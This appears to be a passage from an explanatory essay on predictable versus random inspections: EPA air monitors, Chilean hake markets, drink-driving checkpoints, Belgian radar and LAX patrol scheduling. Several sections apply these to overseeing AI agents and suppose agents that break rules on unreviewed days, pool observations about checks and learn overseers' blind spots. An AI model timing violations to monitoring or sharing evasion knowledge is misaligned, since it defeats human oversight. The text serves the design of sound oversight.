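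Realism also makes results harder to reproduce, because records of real work contain private information and outsiders may not be able to see or run the test. Evaluators can conveniently check whether a test seems realistic to the model by counting its remarks about being tested. But if a developer trains the model to stop making these remarks, the tests will look more realistic even though the model may recognise them as often as before.

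The closest equivalent of measuring cars on the road is to study what models do in real use. Subject to privacy rules, a developer can look for deception or rule-breaking in a sample of users' conversations and tasks, where the model has no artificial test to recognise. But two companies' models have different users who ask for different things, so their rates of misbehaviour are hard to compare. Unlike a car, which encounters hills every day, a model may also go years without an opportunity to do something catastrophic. Such behaviour may already have done damage by the time it shows up.

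Under the European rules, the fixed laboratory test now gives buyers comparable fuel consumption figures, and a varied road test checks whether pollution controls work outside the laboratory. The Commission at first let road emissions exceed the limit by a wide margin, then narrowed the margin as measurements improved. AI evaluators could use fixed benchmarks to compare models, and varied tests and samples of real use to check whether the results hold outside the benchmark. They would have to decide in advance how far these results may differ from the benchmark results, and they don't yet have an agreed equivalent of the conformity factor.

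## Air pollution monitors that run on a published calendar

Volkswagen's software had to detect when a test was under way. Many American air pollution monitors were easier to anticipate because the EPA posted their sampling days on its website for more than twenty years.

### One day in three, six or twelve

Fine particles in the air worsen heart and lung disease. EPA sets limits on them, and state and local agencies run monitors to check whether areas comply. Many monitors draw air through a filter, which a technician must collect for a laboratory to weigh. To reduce this work, EPA lets agencies run some monitors only one day in three, six or twelve. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) cites a 1993 EPA estimate that a site cost about $21,000 a year if it sampled every sixth day and $41,000 if it sampled daily.

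Sites with the same sampling interval sample on the same days across the country. In the EPA (2023) calendar for 2024, sites that sample every three days cover all the dates used by six-day sites, which in turn cover all the dates used by twelve-day sites. A site that samples every six days samples on each day of the week once every 42 days, so its readings don't over-represent weekdays or weekends.

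If an area's readings exceed the limits, its factories may need stricter permits and costly emission controls, and the state can lose federal money for roads. A local study from 2017, cited in the EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025), put the possible cost to San Antonio at up to $36.2 billion. Local governments and factories therefore have a reason to want clean air on sampling days.

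### Satellite measurements on the days off

To find out what happened on the other days, Zou used a NASA satellite that passes over each area at about 10:30 every morning and measures how much the particles in the air weaken sunlight. He compared sampling days with other days around 1,193 one-in-six sites from 2001 to 2013. In simplified form, he estimated

$$\log A_{st}=\alpha+\beta\,\text{off}_t+\varepsilon_{st}$$

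where $A_{st}$ is the satellite's particle measure at site $s$ on day $t$, and $\text{off}_t$ is 1 on days without sampling and 0 otherwise. The estimate of $\beta$ was 0.016, which means that pollution was about 1.6% higher on unmonitored days. Adding controls for weather, season and location barely changed it. Pollution was roughly level over the five days off and dipped on the sampling day.

The estimate is four standard errors from zero, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The gap could still have a cause unrelated to monitoring, such as a quirk in the satellite data that happened to match the calendar, but two further results make that hard to believe.

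The gap exceeded 7% when a county's average in the previous month had been above the annual limit, and it disappeared when pollution was far below the limit. Readings from earlier or later months did not predict the gap. This pattern is what we would expect if people tried harder when they were worried about breaking the limit, whereas a quirk in the satellite data would not grow just after a month of high readings on the ground.

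The other result comes from 490 sites that stopped monitoring. The national calendar continued, so Zou knew when each site would have sampled. The gap averaged 2.1% before the sites closed and −0.1% afterwards. Closing a monitor doesn't change the weather or the satellite's orbit, but it removes the reason to have cleaner air on sampling days. If the two estimates are independent, chance alone would produce a difference this large only about 2% of the time. Agencies don't choose at random which monitors to close, but the gap persisted at sites that stayed open in the same states.

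There was also no gap around sites that sampled daily, or around more than 800 monitors for other hazardous pollutants. Most of the hazardous pollutant monitors follow the six-day calendar too, but no legal limit depends on their readings.

After a monitor closed, pollution rose on the former sampling days and hardly changed on the others. This suggests that people had mostly been reducing pollution on sampling days rather than shifting it to other days. Residents got slightly cleaner air one day in six, but the readings made the air on the other five days look better than it was.

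### Who could respond to the calendar

The EPA Office of Inspector General reports that industry representatives told EPA it isn't worthwhile for factories to find out when monitors are running or to adjust production to the schedule. The first claim is weak, since the calendar was free and online. The second is more convincing for some industries than for others. Coal plants often run around the clock, and changing their output for one day is costly. Makers of wood products use only about 60% of their capacity, so they can more easily choose when to work. Zou found that counties where the wood products industry employs a large share of workers were more likely to have large gaps, though this doesn't identify any plant that adjusted its production.

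A single factory also has a weak incentive to act, because the limit applies to the whole area and its neighbours may keep polluting. Zou therefore suspects that local governments helped to coordinate the response. These governments forecast air quality and know last month's readings, while factories usually do neither.

Some cities seem to have taken the calendar into account. Local governments issue warnings when they expect bad air, asking residents to drive less and save energy. They were 10% more likely to issue a warning on a sampling day, even though bad air is no more likely on those days. The difference amounts to only about 100 of the 6,232 warnings Zou studied, and the warnings may have done some good.

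At least one company allegedly used much more detailed information. Texas gave it readings every five minutes from a nearby monitor, and a national news organisation reported an allegation that the company changed its emissions to keep the readings down. Oklahoma had given the company similar access but revoked it after receiving the same kind of allegation.

### The inspector general's figures

The EPA Office of Inspector General, the agency's internal auditor, looked for similar differences in later data, using daily pollution estimates that combine satellite images, weather data and monitor readings. From 2014 to 2020, pollution was on average about 9% higher when sites that sample every third day were offline and about 4% higher when daily sites were offline. The result for sites that sample every sixth day was inconclusive.

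The office also tested each site separately, using data from 2016 to 2020. The table shows how many sites had a statistically significant difference in each direction.

| Type of site | Sites tested | Dirtier air when offline | Dirtier air when online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermittent | 423 | 151 | 17 |
| Daily | 609 | 22 | 24 |

The office found no proof of malicious behaviour at any site. EPA replied that its own analyses did not support the findings, but did not share those analyses with the office.

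The calendar can't explain the 4% gap at daily sites, because these sites have no scheduled days off. They go offline when equipment fails or when the local agency stops them for maintenance. An agency could schedule maintenance for a day when it expects bad air. It generally has to report only 75% of its scheduled samples, and it explains each missing one with a code. EPA checks few of these entries. In a 2024 audit of the San Francisco Bay Area's agency, EPA selected about 20 data points for detailed review. The office estimates that the agency enters 446,004 data points for fine particles alone over the three years an audit covers.

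The office found no misuse of the codes, and there are innocent explanations. For example, wildfire smoke might disable a monitor on the same day it pollutes the air, and the office did not exclude wildfires. It also did not adjust the averages for differences between sites, so a gap could appear simply because monitors in dirtier places are offline more often.

One-in-three sites also have breakdowns and maintenance, which may explain some of their 9% gap. Subtracting 4% from 9% would not isolate the effect of the calendar, because nobody knows whether these causes are equally common at both types of site.

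The tests of individual sites are more informative. Daily sites with a significant difference were split almost evenly between the two directions, while about 90% of the intermittent ones had dirtier air on days when they were offline. But comparing 151 sites with 22 exaggerates the contrast, because differences are harder to detect at daily sites. Over five years, a site that samples every third day has about 1,218 days off. A daily site that misses 5% of its days has 91, so its difference would have to be roughly twice as large to be detected. This disparity in detection can't explain why the significant differences at intermittent sites were mostly in one direction.

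The pollution estimates themselves might explain the gap. They were produced partly from monitor readings, so they may differ slightly between days with and without a reading nearby, which could create a gap that follows the calendar even if nobody changed their behaviour. Zou's satellite measure avoids this problem, and at one-in-three sites he found a statistically insignificant gap of less than 0.3%. However, he studied earlier years, and he did find a response at one-in-three sites far from any daily monitor. His study is still better evidence that people respond to the calendar than the inspector general's results, which are more useful as a list of sites to investigate.

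### Hiding a regular calendar

The inspector general recommended that EPA give the calendar only to monitoring agencies and their laboratories, and EPA stopped publishing new calendars. In October 2025, EPA's *Sampling Schedule Calendar* page had instructions to ask a regional contact for calendars from 2025 onwards, but it still provided those for 2015 to 2024.

Even if an agency hid its sampling dates, an observer could still learn the interval. Federal rules, reproduced in J. J. Keller's *Operating schedules*, require some monitors to sample at least one day in three. Local agencies must also release their monitoring plans for 30 days of public review each year, according to Sac Metro Air District's *2026 Annual Network Plan* (2026). An observer who knows that a site samples every third day has only three possible calendars to consider.

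An observer can learn the schedule of a one-in-three site by watching it for at most two days. If the site samples on Monday or Tuesday, the observer knows the cycle, and if not, it must sample on Wednesday. A one-in-six site takes at most five days, and a one-in-twelve site at most eleven. All sites with the same interval share a calendar, so an observer needs to watch only one to know the schedule for all of them.

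An observer may be able to work out a monitor's schedule without visiting it. Zou downloaded daily readings from an EPA database, and the dates of such readings show when a monitor was running. Agencies can take up to 90 days after the end of a quarter to submit their data, but this delay hardly matters if the cycle never changes. Old calendars may also help. EPA's *Chemical Speciation Network Sequential Schedule December 2023 Through December 2024* (2023), which covers a related set of monitors, fits a three-day cycle that continues unbroken across New Year. If EPA keeps such a cycle going, anyone with last year's calendar can work out this year's sampling days.

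Keeping the calendar secret may deter a plant manager who would check a website but wouldn't make the small effort to find the dates another way. It wouldn't stop local governments from exploiting the schedule, because the agencies that run the monitors must have the dates. It would also make the problem harder for outsiders to detect, since Zou used the published calendar to find it.

### Drawing the days at random

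A random schedule would protect against an observer who has worked out the rule. The table compares four ways to sample one day in three on average, assuming the observer knows the rule and can see each evening whether the monitor ran that day.

| How EPA chooses the days | Share of days the observer knows in advance will be unmonitored |
|---|---|
| Every third day, published | 67% |
| Every third day, secret | 67%, after at most two days of watching |
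| One random day in each block of three | 33% on average |
| A separate one-in-three draw for each day | 0% |

The third method is less secure than the fourth because, once the monitor has run, a polluter can emit for the rest of the block without being sampled. The fourth method draws separately for each day, so past sampling gives no information about tomorrow.

EPA uses these monitors to estimate an area's pollution. Sampling on random days would make those estimates more accurate even if nobody polluted less. If polluters can't tell which days will be sampled, those days will on average resemble the others. An experiment in Chilean fish markets tested whether unpredictable checks also improve behaviour.

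Random sampling dates would be harder to plan for, because technicians have to visit the sites and laboratories have to supply and weigh the filters. A regular calendar lets them schedule this work months ahead, whereas random draws might require samples on several days in a row and then none for a week. EPA could draw all the dates at the start of the year, but Zou points out that local governments might then pass them on to polluters. Telling agencies the night before would leave less time to warn polluters, but also less time to send a technician.

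Newer monitors avoid the problem by measuring continuously. They cost more to buy, but the EPA Office of Inspector General puts their average total cost at $22,456 a year, against $41,151 for a filter-based monitor. The share of fine-particle sites that run intermittently fell from 58% in 2014 to 20% in 2023. Some states have resisted newer equipment because they feared higher readings, according to Carrier Management (2020). An agency can also still switch off a continuous monitor when pollution is high.

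### Checking with a second measurement

The inspector general's other recommendation was to compare monitor readings regularly with independent data. EPA agreed to build a screening tool for this by 30 January 2026. In a Federal News Network interview that month, *Does your air quality data tell the whole story?* (2026), an assistant inspector general could not say whether EPA was using such tools.

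A second measurement can reveal a gap even if everyone knows the calendar, but satellites can't measure particles under clouds or tell whether the particles are near the ground. The satellite Zou used also passes over on a schedule, so a factory could avoid it by polluting at night. To avoid both checks, the factory would have to keep its emissions low all day on sampling days and every morning on other days, which leaves fewer hours to pollute undetected. The gap also doesn't show who caused it, so someone still has to investigate on site.

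An organisation could use Zou's method to check an AI agent. Suppose the payments office reviews the agent's work every Friday but keeps complete logs all week. A separate team could later use the logs to compare how often the agent broke rules on Fridays and on other days. If it broke more rules on unreviewed days, the team could check whether the difference was larger when the agent had more to gain, and whether it disappeared after the office told the agent that the Friday reviews had ended permanently. The agent must not be able to alter the logs or know which of them the team will read.

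The industry's argument about cost would offer little reassurance about AI agents. A power plant can't easily change its output for one day, but an agent can very easily behave differently from one task to the next. However, the pollution gap appeared only where people had something to lose from a bad reading, and an agent that gains nothing by breaking the rules has no reason to time its behaviour to the monitoring schedule.

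## Predictable and unpredictable inspections in Chilean fish markets

Zou could compare days with and without air sampling, but he could not compare fixed schedules with random ones because all the monitors followed fixed schedules. In September 2015, Chile's fisheries agency, Sernapesca, let two economists test both kinds of inspection schedule on vendors who sold illegal fish.

### A month without hake

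Chileans on low and middle incomes eat more hake than any other fish. Chile bans catching and selling it every September, when it reproduces. The fishing villages are scattered along the coast and the boats go out at night, so Sernapesca inspects the outdoor markets instead. A vendor caught with hake loses the fish and pays a $200 fine, about two weeks' earnings.

The vendors move between markets in groups. A group might sell at one market on Sundays and Wednesdays and at another on Tuesdays and Fridays. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022), in *Slippery Fish*, use the term "circuit" for the markets that a group serves. They randomly assigned 83 of 106 circuits to receive inspections and 23 to receive none. In 39 of the 83, inspectors were to follow a consistent schedule, such as Mondays and Wednesdays at 9 a.m. In the other 44, the researchers drew new days each week. They also planned two visits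 a week for 34 of the 83 circuits and one a week for the other 49.

Fines would have been a poor measure of illegal sales because vendors who hid their fish well were not fined. The researchers therefore sent 29 undercover shoppers, mostly women in their forties, to try to buy hake on about 900 visits to stalls. The shoppers did not know which markets Sernapesca was inspecting, and the inspectors did not know about the study. The inspectors found illegal hake at 11% of the stalls they checked, about a third of the shoppers' rate.

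### What a visit teaches

An inspection makes a vendor expect more inspections, but it also shows her how the inspectors search. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak's model includes both effects. Suppose that inspectors have made $Y$ visits before market day $t$. The vendor's estimate of the chance of a visit that day is

$$\hat\theta_t=\frac{a+Y}{a+b+t-1}$$

The numbers $a$ and $b$ represent what she believed before the campaign, as if she had already seen $a$ days with a visit and $b$ days without one. If $a=1$ and $b=19$, her initial estimate is 5%. If inspectors then come on four of the first ten days, her estimate on day 11 is 5/30, or about 17%.

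Let $V$ be what she gains from a day of illegal sales and $K$ the fine. If she displays the hake openly, she expects to make $V-K\hat\theta_t$. She can also hide it, which costs her $c$ in lost custom but gives her a chance $g$ of avoiding the fine when an inspector comes. She then expects to make

$$V-c-K\hat\theta_t(1-g)$$

In the model, $g$ increases with every visit, since she may notice, for example, that inspectors rarely look in the coolers at the back.

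Suppose the vendor gains $30 a day from open sales and the fine is $200, ignoring the confiscated fish. Open sales pay as long as she thinks the chance of a visit is below 15%. This is her *deterrence threshold*, the chance of being caught above which a violation no longer pays. At 17% she would lose about $3 a day on average, so she stops selling openly. But if hiding her sales costs $5 a day and she has learned enough from the four visits to avoid the fine 60% of the time, hidden sales still earn her about $12 a day. Inspectors would have to convince her that the chance of a visit was above 31% to stop those too.

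More frequent inspections can therefore lead to more sales for a while. In the researchers' simulations, frequent visits cut sales faster at first, but vendors then learn to hide fish sooner and for a time sell more than vendors who see fewer inspectors. Once all vendors have learned most of what they can, frequent visits deter more again. An earlier version of the paper, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2019), *Slippery Fish*, credits a similar idea to Okat (2016), whose theory implies that auditing less often can sometimes deter more fraud.

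Vendors in the model also keep a separate estimate for each market. If inspectors always go to the Sunday market, the vendor learns to sell hake on Tuesday instead.

### The effects on sales

The table shows how much inspections reduced the chance that a shopper could buy hake in any form, including hidden fish. The figures are percentage points, relative to circuits with neither inspections nor the information campaign described below. Sales in those circuits fell by 36 points after the first week, so the table gives only the additional fall in inspected circuits.

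| Inspections | Additional fall in availability | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable schedule | 6.0 | 8.3 |
| Unpredictable schedule | 19.2 | 9.4 |
| Twice a week | 7.0 | 9.5 |
| Once a week | 16.2 | 9.0 |

Unpredictable inspections had a clear effect, while predictable ones did not. The size of that effect is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1 to 38 points. The difference between the two schedules is better established, since chance would produce a gap this large less than 4% of the time if they worked equally well.

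The finding on frequency is much weaker. Chance alone would produce a gap like the one between weekly and twice-weekly visits 28% of the time, and the data are compatible with frequent visits being somewhat better. Still, frequent inspections cost Sernapesca almost twice as much, and the researchers detected no benefit from the extra visits.

The inspectors did not follow the plan closely, which makes the results harder to interpret. Only 69% of the circuits assigned to inspections received any. The once-a-week circuits averaged about 1.4 visits over the whole month, and the twice-a-week circuits about 4.1. Many vendors must therefore have seen too few inspections to learn much about the schedule. Circuits on unpredictable schedules also received slightly more visits, about 2.7 on average against 2.4 for predictable ones, which may explain a small part of their advantage.

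Unpredictable inspections cost more because staff had to be available on more days, but only 10% more, according to Sernapesca's records. The researchers estimate that each hake saved cost $4.51 with unpredictable inspections and $13.11 with predictable ones.

### Coolers, ice and other markets

Vendors evaded the inspectors in two main ways. Some kept hake out of sight, often in a cooler behind their price board, and sold it to customers who asked. Others put it on ice and claimed to have frozen it in August, before the ban. Selling frozen hake was also illegal, but inspectors were much less likely to fine vendors for it. Many vendors told the shoppers that the "frozen" fish was really fresh.

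In the inspected circuits, 7.2% of vendors sold supposedly frozen hake and 3.2% sold it from hiding. By the end of the month, nearly 70% of the stalls there that still sold hake used one of these methods. After a fourth inspection, almost every vendor still selling hake did. The researchers had not planned their tests of learning in advance, so these patterns deserve less confidence than the comparison of schedules. But it is hard to think of a reason other than learning why vendors would start hiding fish a few weeks into an inspection campaign, given that the shoppers found no hidden fish six months later.

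Because of these evasions, an agency that looked only at open displays would have overestimated the inspections' success. Inspections alone reduced sales of fresh hake on open display by 17.8 points (standard error 8.2). The fall in all hake sales, including hidden and frozen fish, was 13.0 points (8.9), which is not statistically significant.

The evidence that vendors moved their sales to other markets is less clear. In circuits with more than two markets, hake was about 30 percentage points more common in the inspected markets than in the others in the first half of the month. In the second half, the difference almost disappeared. Vendors may have moved their hake sales, or they may have stopped selling hake where they had met an inspector. Sernapesca also chose which markets in a circuit to visit, partly for convenience, so the inspected markets may have differed from the start.

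Vendors who had never been inspected may have heard about the inspections. About 4% of vendors in uninspected markets within 10 km of an inspected circuit hid or froze hake, compared with none in uninspected markets further away.

Sernapesca also ran a campaign of letters, flyers and posters asking residents not to buy hake in September. On its own, the campaign reduced sales by 13.1 points (7.4), and vendors did not respond by hiding fish. It made illegal sales less profitable by reducing demand, so it did not depend on catching vendors. It cost $4.98 per fish, slightly more than unpredictable inspections, but the government chose to expand it, partly because it expected vendors to keep finding new ways around inspectors.

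### Drink-driving checkpoints in Rajasthan

Police in the Indian state of Rajasthan joined a similar experiment with breath tests for drivers. Researchers randomly chose 123 of 183 police stations to set up checkpoints and gave the others no special instructions (J-PAL, *Deterring Drunk Driving in India*). Each participating station either kept its checkpoint at the best location or rotated it among three (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2019, *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources*).

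Rotating checkpoints reduced accidents at night by 17% and deaths at night by 25%, while fixed checkpoints had no significant effect. This was despite the fixed checkpoints being in the best location and the rotating ones spending much of their time in worse places. The figures cover a two-month crackdown and the six weeks after it.

Banerjee and colleagues model drivers as facing a *multi-armed bandit* problem, named after a gambler who can find out which of several slot machines pays best only by playing them. Drivers similarly learn about a road mainly by using it. If the police are always on the main road, a drunk driver who tries a back road finds it clear and keeps using it, but if the checkpoint moves, the back road may have police on it next week. Chicago Policy Review's *Drunk Drivers* reports that when checkpoints moved, taking an alternative route was no longer the best choice.

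The researchers used their estimates of how drivers learn to design a better plan. Under it, half of all checks would take place on roads that had less drink-driving to begin with (Banerjee 2017, the trial's registry entry). Those checks catch fewer people, but they make the back roads less attractive to drivers trying to avoid the police.

Offenders also take time to learn, which is an argument for fixed checkpoints in a very short campaign. Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues point out in an early draft that police may be able to concentrate on the worst place before offenders realise a crackdown has begun. In this experiment, however, drivers adapted quickly enough that rotating checkpoints worked better over two months.

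### When it pays to announce

Unpredictable checks worked better in both experiments. But when there are too few inspectors to deter people everywhere, there is also a good argument for telling people exactly where the checks will be.

Suppose that speeding is worth 20 to a driver and the fine is 100. Drivers obey the limit if they have at least a 20% chance of being caught. Two roads have 1,000 drivers each, and the drivers know the chance of being caught on each road. The police can divide their officers between the roads, but the chances on the two roads can total at most 30%, or 40% with more officers.

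| Total capacity | Road A | Road B | Drivers who speed | Drivers caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30%, divided evenly | 15% | 15% | 2,000 | 300 |
| 30%, all announced on road A | 30% | 0% | 1,000 | 0 |
| 40%, divided evenly | 20% | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| 40%, all announced on road A | 40% | 0% | 1,000 | 0 |

With 30%, dividing the patrols deters nobody, because each road gets 15%, which is below the threshold. Concentrating them on one road and announcing it stops offences there. With 40%, the police can stop offences on both roads by dividing the patrols, so concentrating them would only leave one road unprotected.

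Lazear (2004), in *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test*, gives the general rule. If $G$ officers can each watch one mile of a road system with $Z$ miles, random patrols give a driver an expected fine of $KG/Z$ on any mile. The police should announce where they are when

$$\frac{KG}{Z}<V<K$$

The left-hand inequality means that random patrols are too sparse to deter anyone, and the right-hand inequality means that punishment would deter people if it were certain. If the expected fine from random patrols is at least $V$, the police should keep the patrol locations secret.

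Lazear applies the same reasoning to exams. Young children find spellings hard to learn, and might learn none if the test could include any word in the language. If the teacher announces ten words, they learn those ten. Graduate students learn more easily, so a lecturer can choose not to announce the questions and expect them to study the whole subject.

Announcements can also be partial. On the July 4 weekend in 2004, the California Highway Patrol announced that it would look for drunk drivers along 250 miles of Interstate 80. Drivers didn't know where along that stretch the officers would be.

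Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak's model leads to the same conclusion for the long run. Inspectors should visit all of a circuit's markets equally often if they have enough capacity, and concentrate on one if they don't. In the earlier illustration, a vendor who knows how to hide fish is deterred only if the chance of inspection is above 31%. If inspectors have a combined chance of 50% to divide between two markets, they can deter her in one but not in both. Before she learned to hide fish, 15% in each would have been enough. So when offenders learn to evade inspections, announcing them can become more effective than keeping them secret.

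### Crackdowns on Belgian motorways

Real offenders differ in how high the risk of being caught must be to deter them. In *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns*, Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2010) imagine a group of 100 people. Half would never commit a crime, and the other half would unless they were certain of being caught. The police can check 50 people but can't tell the two kinds apart. If they check people at random, 50 people commit crimes. If they announce that they will check everyone with brown eyes, and half of each kind has brown eyes, only 25 people commit crimes.

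Eye colour is an arbitrary choice, but people can't change it, which matters because a crackdown on one group achieves little if its members can easily join another. Eeckhout and colleagues also prove that the police never need more than two levels of checking to minimise crime, whatever the mix of thresholds. The lower level can be above zero. They criticise Lazear for considering only plans that leave some places unchecked, since a few checks there will often deter some people.

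The researchers applied the theory to police radar in the Belgian province of East Flanders from 2000 to 2003. The police announced a section of motorway and a six-hour period, but not the direction, the exact place or how long the radar would run. On the two main motorways, drivers on an announced section had a 20% to 24% chance of being monitored, compared with about 1% to 2% at other times.

Announcements reduced the share of drivers going fast enough to get a ticket by 5.0% to 15.5% on one motorway and by 8.0% to 18.7% on the other, depending on the statistical method. Most of these drivers kept speeding even when they were more than ten times as likely to be monitored. Some may not have heard the announcement, and others may have thought speeding was worth the risk of a fine. The two-road example has sharp thresholds, so it makes announcements look more effective than they were here.

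The study compares announced sections with unannounced ones. It does not include a period in which the police spread the same number of radar hours evenly, so the claim that crackdowns reduce speeding more than even coverage depends on the theory.

The Belgian drivers also had little reason to switch roads. Slowing down by 20 km/h on a 40 km section adds about three minutes, and the alternative was country roads with lower limits and traffic lights. But the Chilean vendors already had a place at another market, and drunk drivers in Rajasthan could take a back road. An announced check is more likely to work when the offender can't easily do the same thing elsewhere. An AI agent that can split a payment, rename it or send it through another department would be more like the fish vendors than the Belgian drivers.

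### Faster learners and shared lessons

No AI system took part in these experiments, so any application to AI is an inference from the models. For an AI agent, the equivalent of the gain might be finishing a task, and the equivalent of the fine might be having its work undone or being shut down. If the agent's behaviour does not depend on such consequences, no inspection schedule will deter it, though inspections can still catch it.

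Suppose that 20 copies of an agent start with the same beliefs, gains and costs as the vendor in the earlier illustration, and that the real chance of a check is 40% a day. After ten days with four checks, a copy on its own would estimate the chance at 17%, which is below the threshold of 31%, and keep breaking the rules in secret. If the copies pool their observations, they have 200 days and about 80 checks between them. Their estimate is then 81/220, or about 37%, which is above the threshold, so they stop.

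Faster learning can therefore strengthen deterrence when there are more checks than the agents expected. But the copies would also pool what they learn about evasion. If this raised their chance of escaping detection from 60% to 80%, their threshold would rise from 31% to 63%, and they would all continue. Whether shared learning helps the overseers depends on how much the copies can discover about the overseers' blind spots.

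Sharing would also weaken the case for infrequent inspections. In the fish-market model, rarer visits help because each vendor needs several to learn how to hide fish. Twenty copies of an AI system that each go through one inspection could together learn from twenty in a day. Even without direct communication, later copies could read earlier ones' notes, as agents did in the UK AISI test, or developers could train a new AI model on records of past inspections.

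A fast learner could also exploit patterns that the fish vendors probably missed. The Chilean researchers chose inspection days at random but fixed the number of visits per week, which has the same weakness as sampling the air on one random day in each block of three. In a circuit that operates five days a week and is due one visit, a vendor who knew this would be safe for the rest of the week after the visit, an average of two days out of five. Few vendors saw enough inspections to work this out, but an AI agent with access to an inspection log could do so easily.

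*Statistical Constraints* (2014) describes a "memoryless" scheduling method that avoids this problem, much as a separate random draw each day would. For an average of, say, one inspection every five days, a planner rejects any schedule in which the gaps between visits fail a statistical test for memorylessness. Long gaps are an unavoidable drawback. With an independent one-in-five chance of inspection each day, about 11% of ten-day periods would have none.

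A vendor who knows that inspectors always ignore the cooler can keep illegal fish there, even if the inspection dates are random. An organisation should therefore vary what its reviewers examine as well as when they do it. Sernapesca's inspectors had to search each stall in front of the vendor, but reviewers can read an AI agent's logs without the agent knowing, so the agent need not learn anything from a check that finds nothing. Such checks would still deter the agent only if it believed they took place.

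Copies also share the consequences if the organisation treats a violation by one as evidence about all of them. This would be reasonable because they run the same model, whereas one fish vendor's dishonesty is weaker evidence about another vendor. If each of 20 copies has an independent 5% chance of being caught, the chance that at least one is caught is 64%. If the organisation then withdraws all 20, even a weak check carries a much larger penalty for the group.

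Finally, overseers of an AI system may care more about finding violations than about deterring them. In the two-road example with 30% capacity, dividing the patrols catches 300 drivers but deters nobody, while announcing them halves the speeding but catches no one. Lazear notes a similar conflict in tax, where a short-staffed authority deters more fraud by announcing its audits but collects more money by keeping them secret. A developer that catches a model breaking rules can investigate and retrain it, but one that only deters it may learn nothing about what it does unobserved. If the payments office has too few reviewers, it could announce that they will check every payment to a new supplier, where a mistake could be expensive. It could also secretly sample the other payments to find out what the agent does when it expects no check.

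## Randomised patrols at airports

Airport police have a harder scheduling problem than the fisheries inspectors in Chile, because some of the places they guard matter much more than others. If they give every terminal the same chance of a patrol, they spend much of their time where an attack would do little harm, but if they always guard the most valuable terminal, an attacker can go to another one. In 2007 the police at Los Angeles International Airport (LAX) began using a computer program to weigh these risks and draw up their schedules.

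### Alternating checkpoints

LAX has eight terminals and served 60 to 70 million passengers a year at the time. The police could not stop cars on all five inbound roads at once or keep a bomb-sniffing dog in every terminal. According to Pita, Jain and colleagues in *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security*, the police asked for random schedules because anyone who watched a fixed one for long enough could plan around it.

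The police had already tried to vary the checkpoints by hand. Jain, Tsai and colleagues (2010) report in *Software Assistants for Randomized Patrol Planning for the LAX Airport Police* that, in those earlier schedules, no checkpoint appeared in the same place two days running. An attacker who saw a checkpoint on one road therefore knew that the road would be clear the next day. If the police had drawn one of the five roads at random each day, the same road would have come up twice running about one day in five, and a month without repeats would have occurred only about once in 650 months.

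Psychologists have known since at least the 1970s that people are bad at producing random sequences. Someone who makes up a series of coin tosses usually switches between heads and tails too often, because long runs don't look random. The police may have avoided repeats for the same reason. Tambe, Jain and colleagues write in *Game Theory for Security* that human schedulers are similarly poor at planning unpredictable ticket inspections on the Los Angeles Metro.

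Researchers at the University of Southern California developed the program, called ARMOR (Assistant for Randomized Monitoring Over Routes). It began scheduling checkpoints in August 2007 and dog patrols that November. By January 2009 officers had inspected 285,589 vehicles at the checkpoints it scheduled.

### One patrol and two terminals

Suppose the police have one patrol to guard two terminals. A successful attack is worth 6 to the attacker at terminal A and 3 at terminal B, and the police lose the same amount. If he meets the patrol, he gets nothing.

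The police can use a mixed strategy, which here is the probability $p$ that the patrol goes to terminal A. The police commit to $p$ first. The attacker watches long enough to learn $p$ and then chooses a terminal, but he doesn't know the *draw*, meaning where the patrol will be on the day. This is a *Stackelberg game*, named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, in which one side commits first and the other responds.

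The attacker expects to gain $6(1-p)$ at terminal A and $3p$ at terminal B, and he picks the larger.

| Chance that the patrol is at A | Expected gain at A | Expected gain at B | What the police concede |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 50% | 3 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 67% | 2 | 2 | 2 |

A fixed patrol at the richer terminal does no better than an even split. The best plan makes both terminals equally attractive:

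$$6(1-p)=3p\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=\tfrac23$$

If the patrol spent more time at A, the attacker would gain more than 2 at B, and if it spent less, he would gain more than 2 at A.

The police could publish this plan and the attacker would still gain no more than 2 on average, as long as each day's draw stayed secret. If he learned the draw, he would always go to the empty terminal. He would then gain 3 two-thirds of the time and 6 one-third of the time, or 4 on average.

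In some games, commitment also helps the side that moves first, the leader, by changing what the other side wants to do. In a small example from Pita and colleagues, the leader gets 2 if both sides choose at the same time. If the leader first commits to choosing between its two actions with equal probability, the other side switches to a response that gives the leader 3.5. The police get no such benefit at the two terminals, because they lose exactly what the attacker gains.

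ARMOR's model is more general and keeps separate values for the two sides. For example, an attacker whom the police catch may still value the publicity. If $c_t$ is the chance that the police cover target $t$, an attacker there expects

$$U(t)=c_t\,U^{\text{covered}}(t)+(1-c_t)\,U^{\text{uncovered}}(t)$$

In an illustration by Jain and colleagues, an attacker gains 30 at an uncovered target and loses 10 at a covered one. If the police cover target $t$ with probability $c_t$, his expected payoff from attacking it is $30-40c_t$, so he no longer expects to gain once the chance of meeting the police reaches 75%. ARMOR searches for the coverage probabilities that leave the police best off when the attacker responds by choosing his best target, then uses them to draw a random schedule.

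### More than one kind of attacker

The police don't know who might attack. A well-financed terrorist group and an amateur may choose different targets and could do very different amounts of damage. ARMOR therefore uses a *Bayesian* version of the game, in which each type of attacker has its own values and the police estimate how likely each type is.

Suppose that the attacker in the two-terminal example is a professional. There may also be an amateur, who can do less harm and finds terminal B easier to reach, so that A is worth 1 to him and B is worth 2. If the chance of facing the professional is $q$, the police expect to lose

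$$q\max\{6(1-p),\,3p\}+(1-q)\max\{1-p,\,2p\}$$

If the attacker has a 20% chance of being the professional and an 80% chance of being the amateur, the best plan is to patrol terminal A one-third of the time. The airport then concedes 4 to the professional but only 0.67 to the amateur, or about 1.33 on average. If the chance of the professional rises above 25%, the best plan is again to patrol terminal A two-thirds of the time.

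A small error in estimating $q$ can therefore matter a lot near 25% and not at all elsewhere. Pita and colleagues tested this with two types of attacker at LAX and found that ARMOR's plan stayed the same while the probability of each type varied between 10% and 90%. That is reassuring about their example, but the police could still have left out a type of attacker altogether.

### Air marshals

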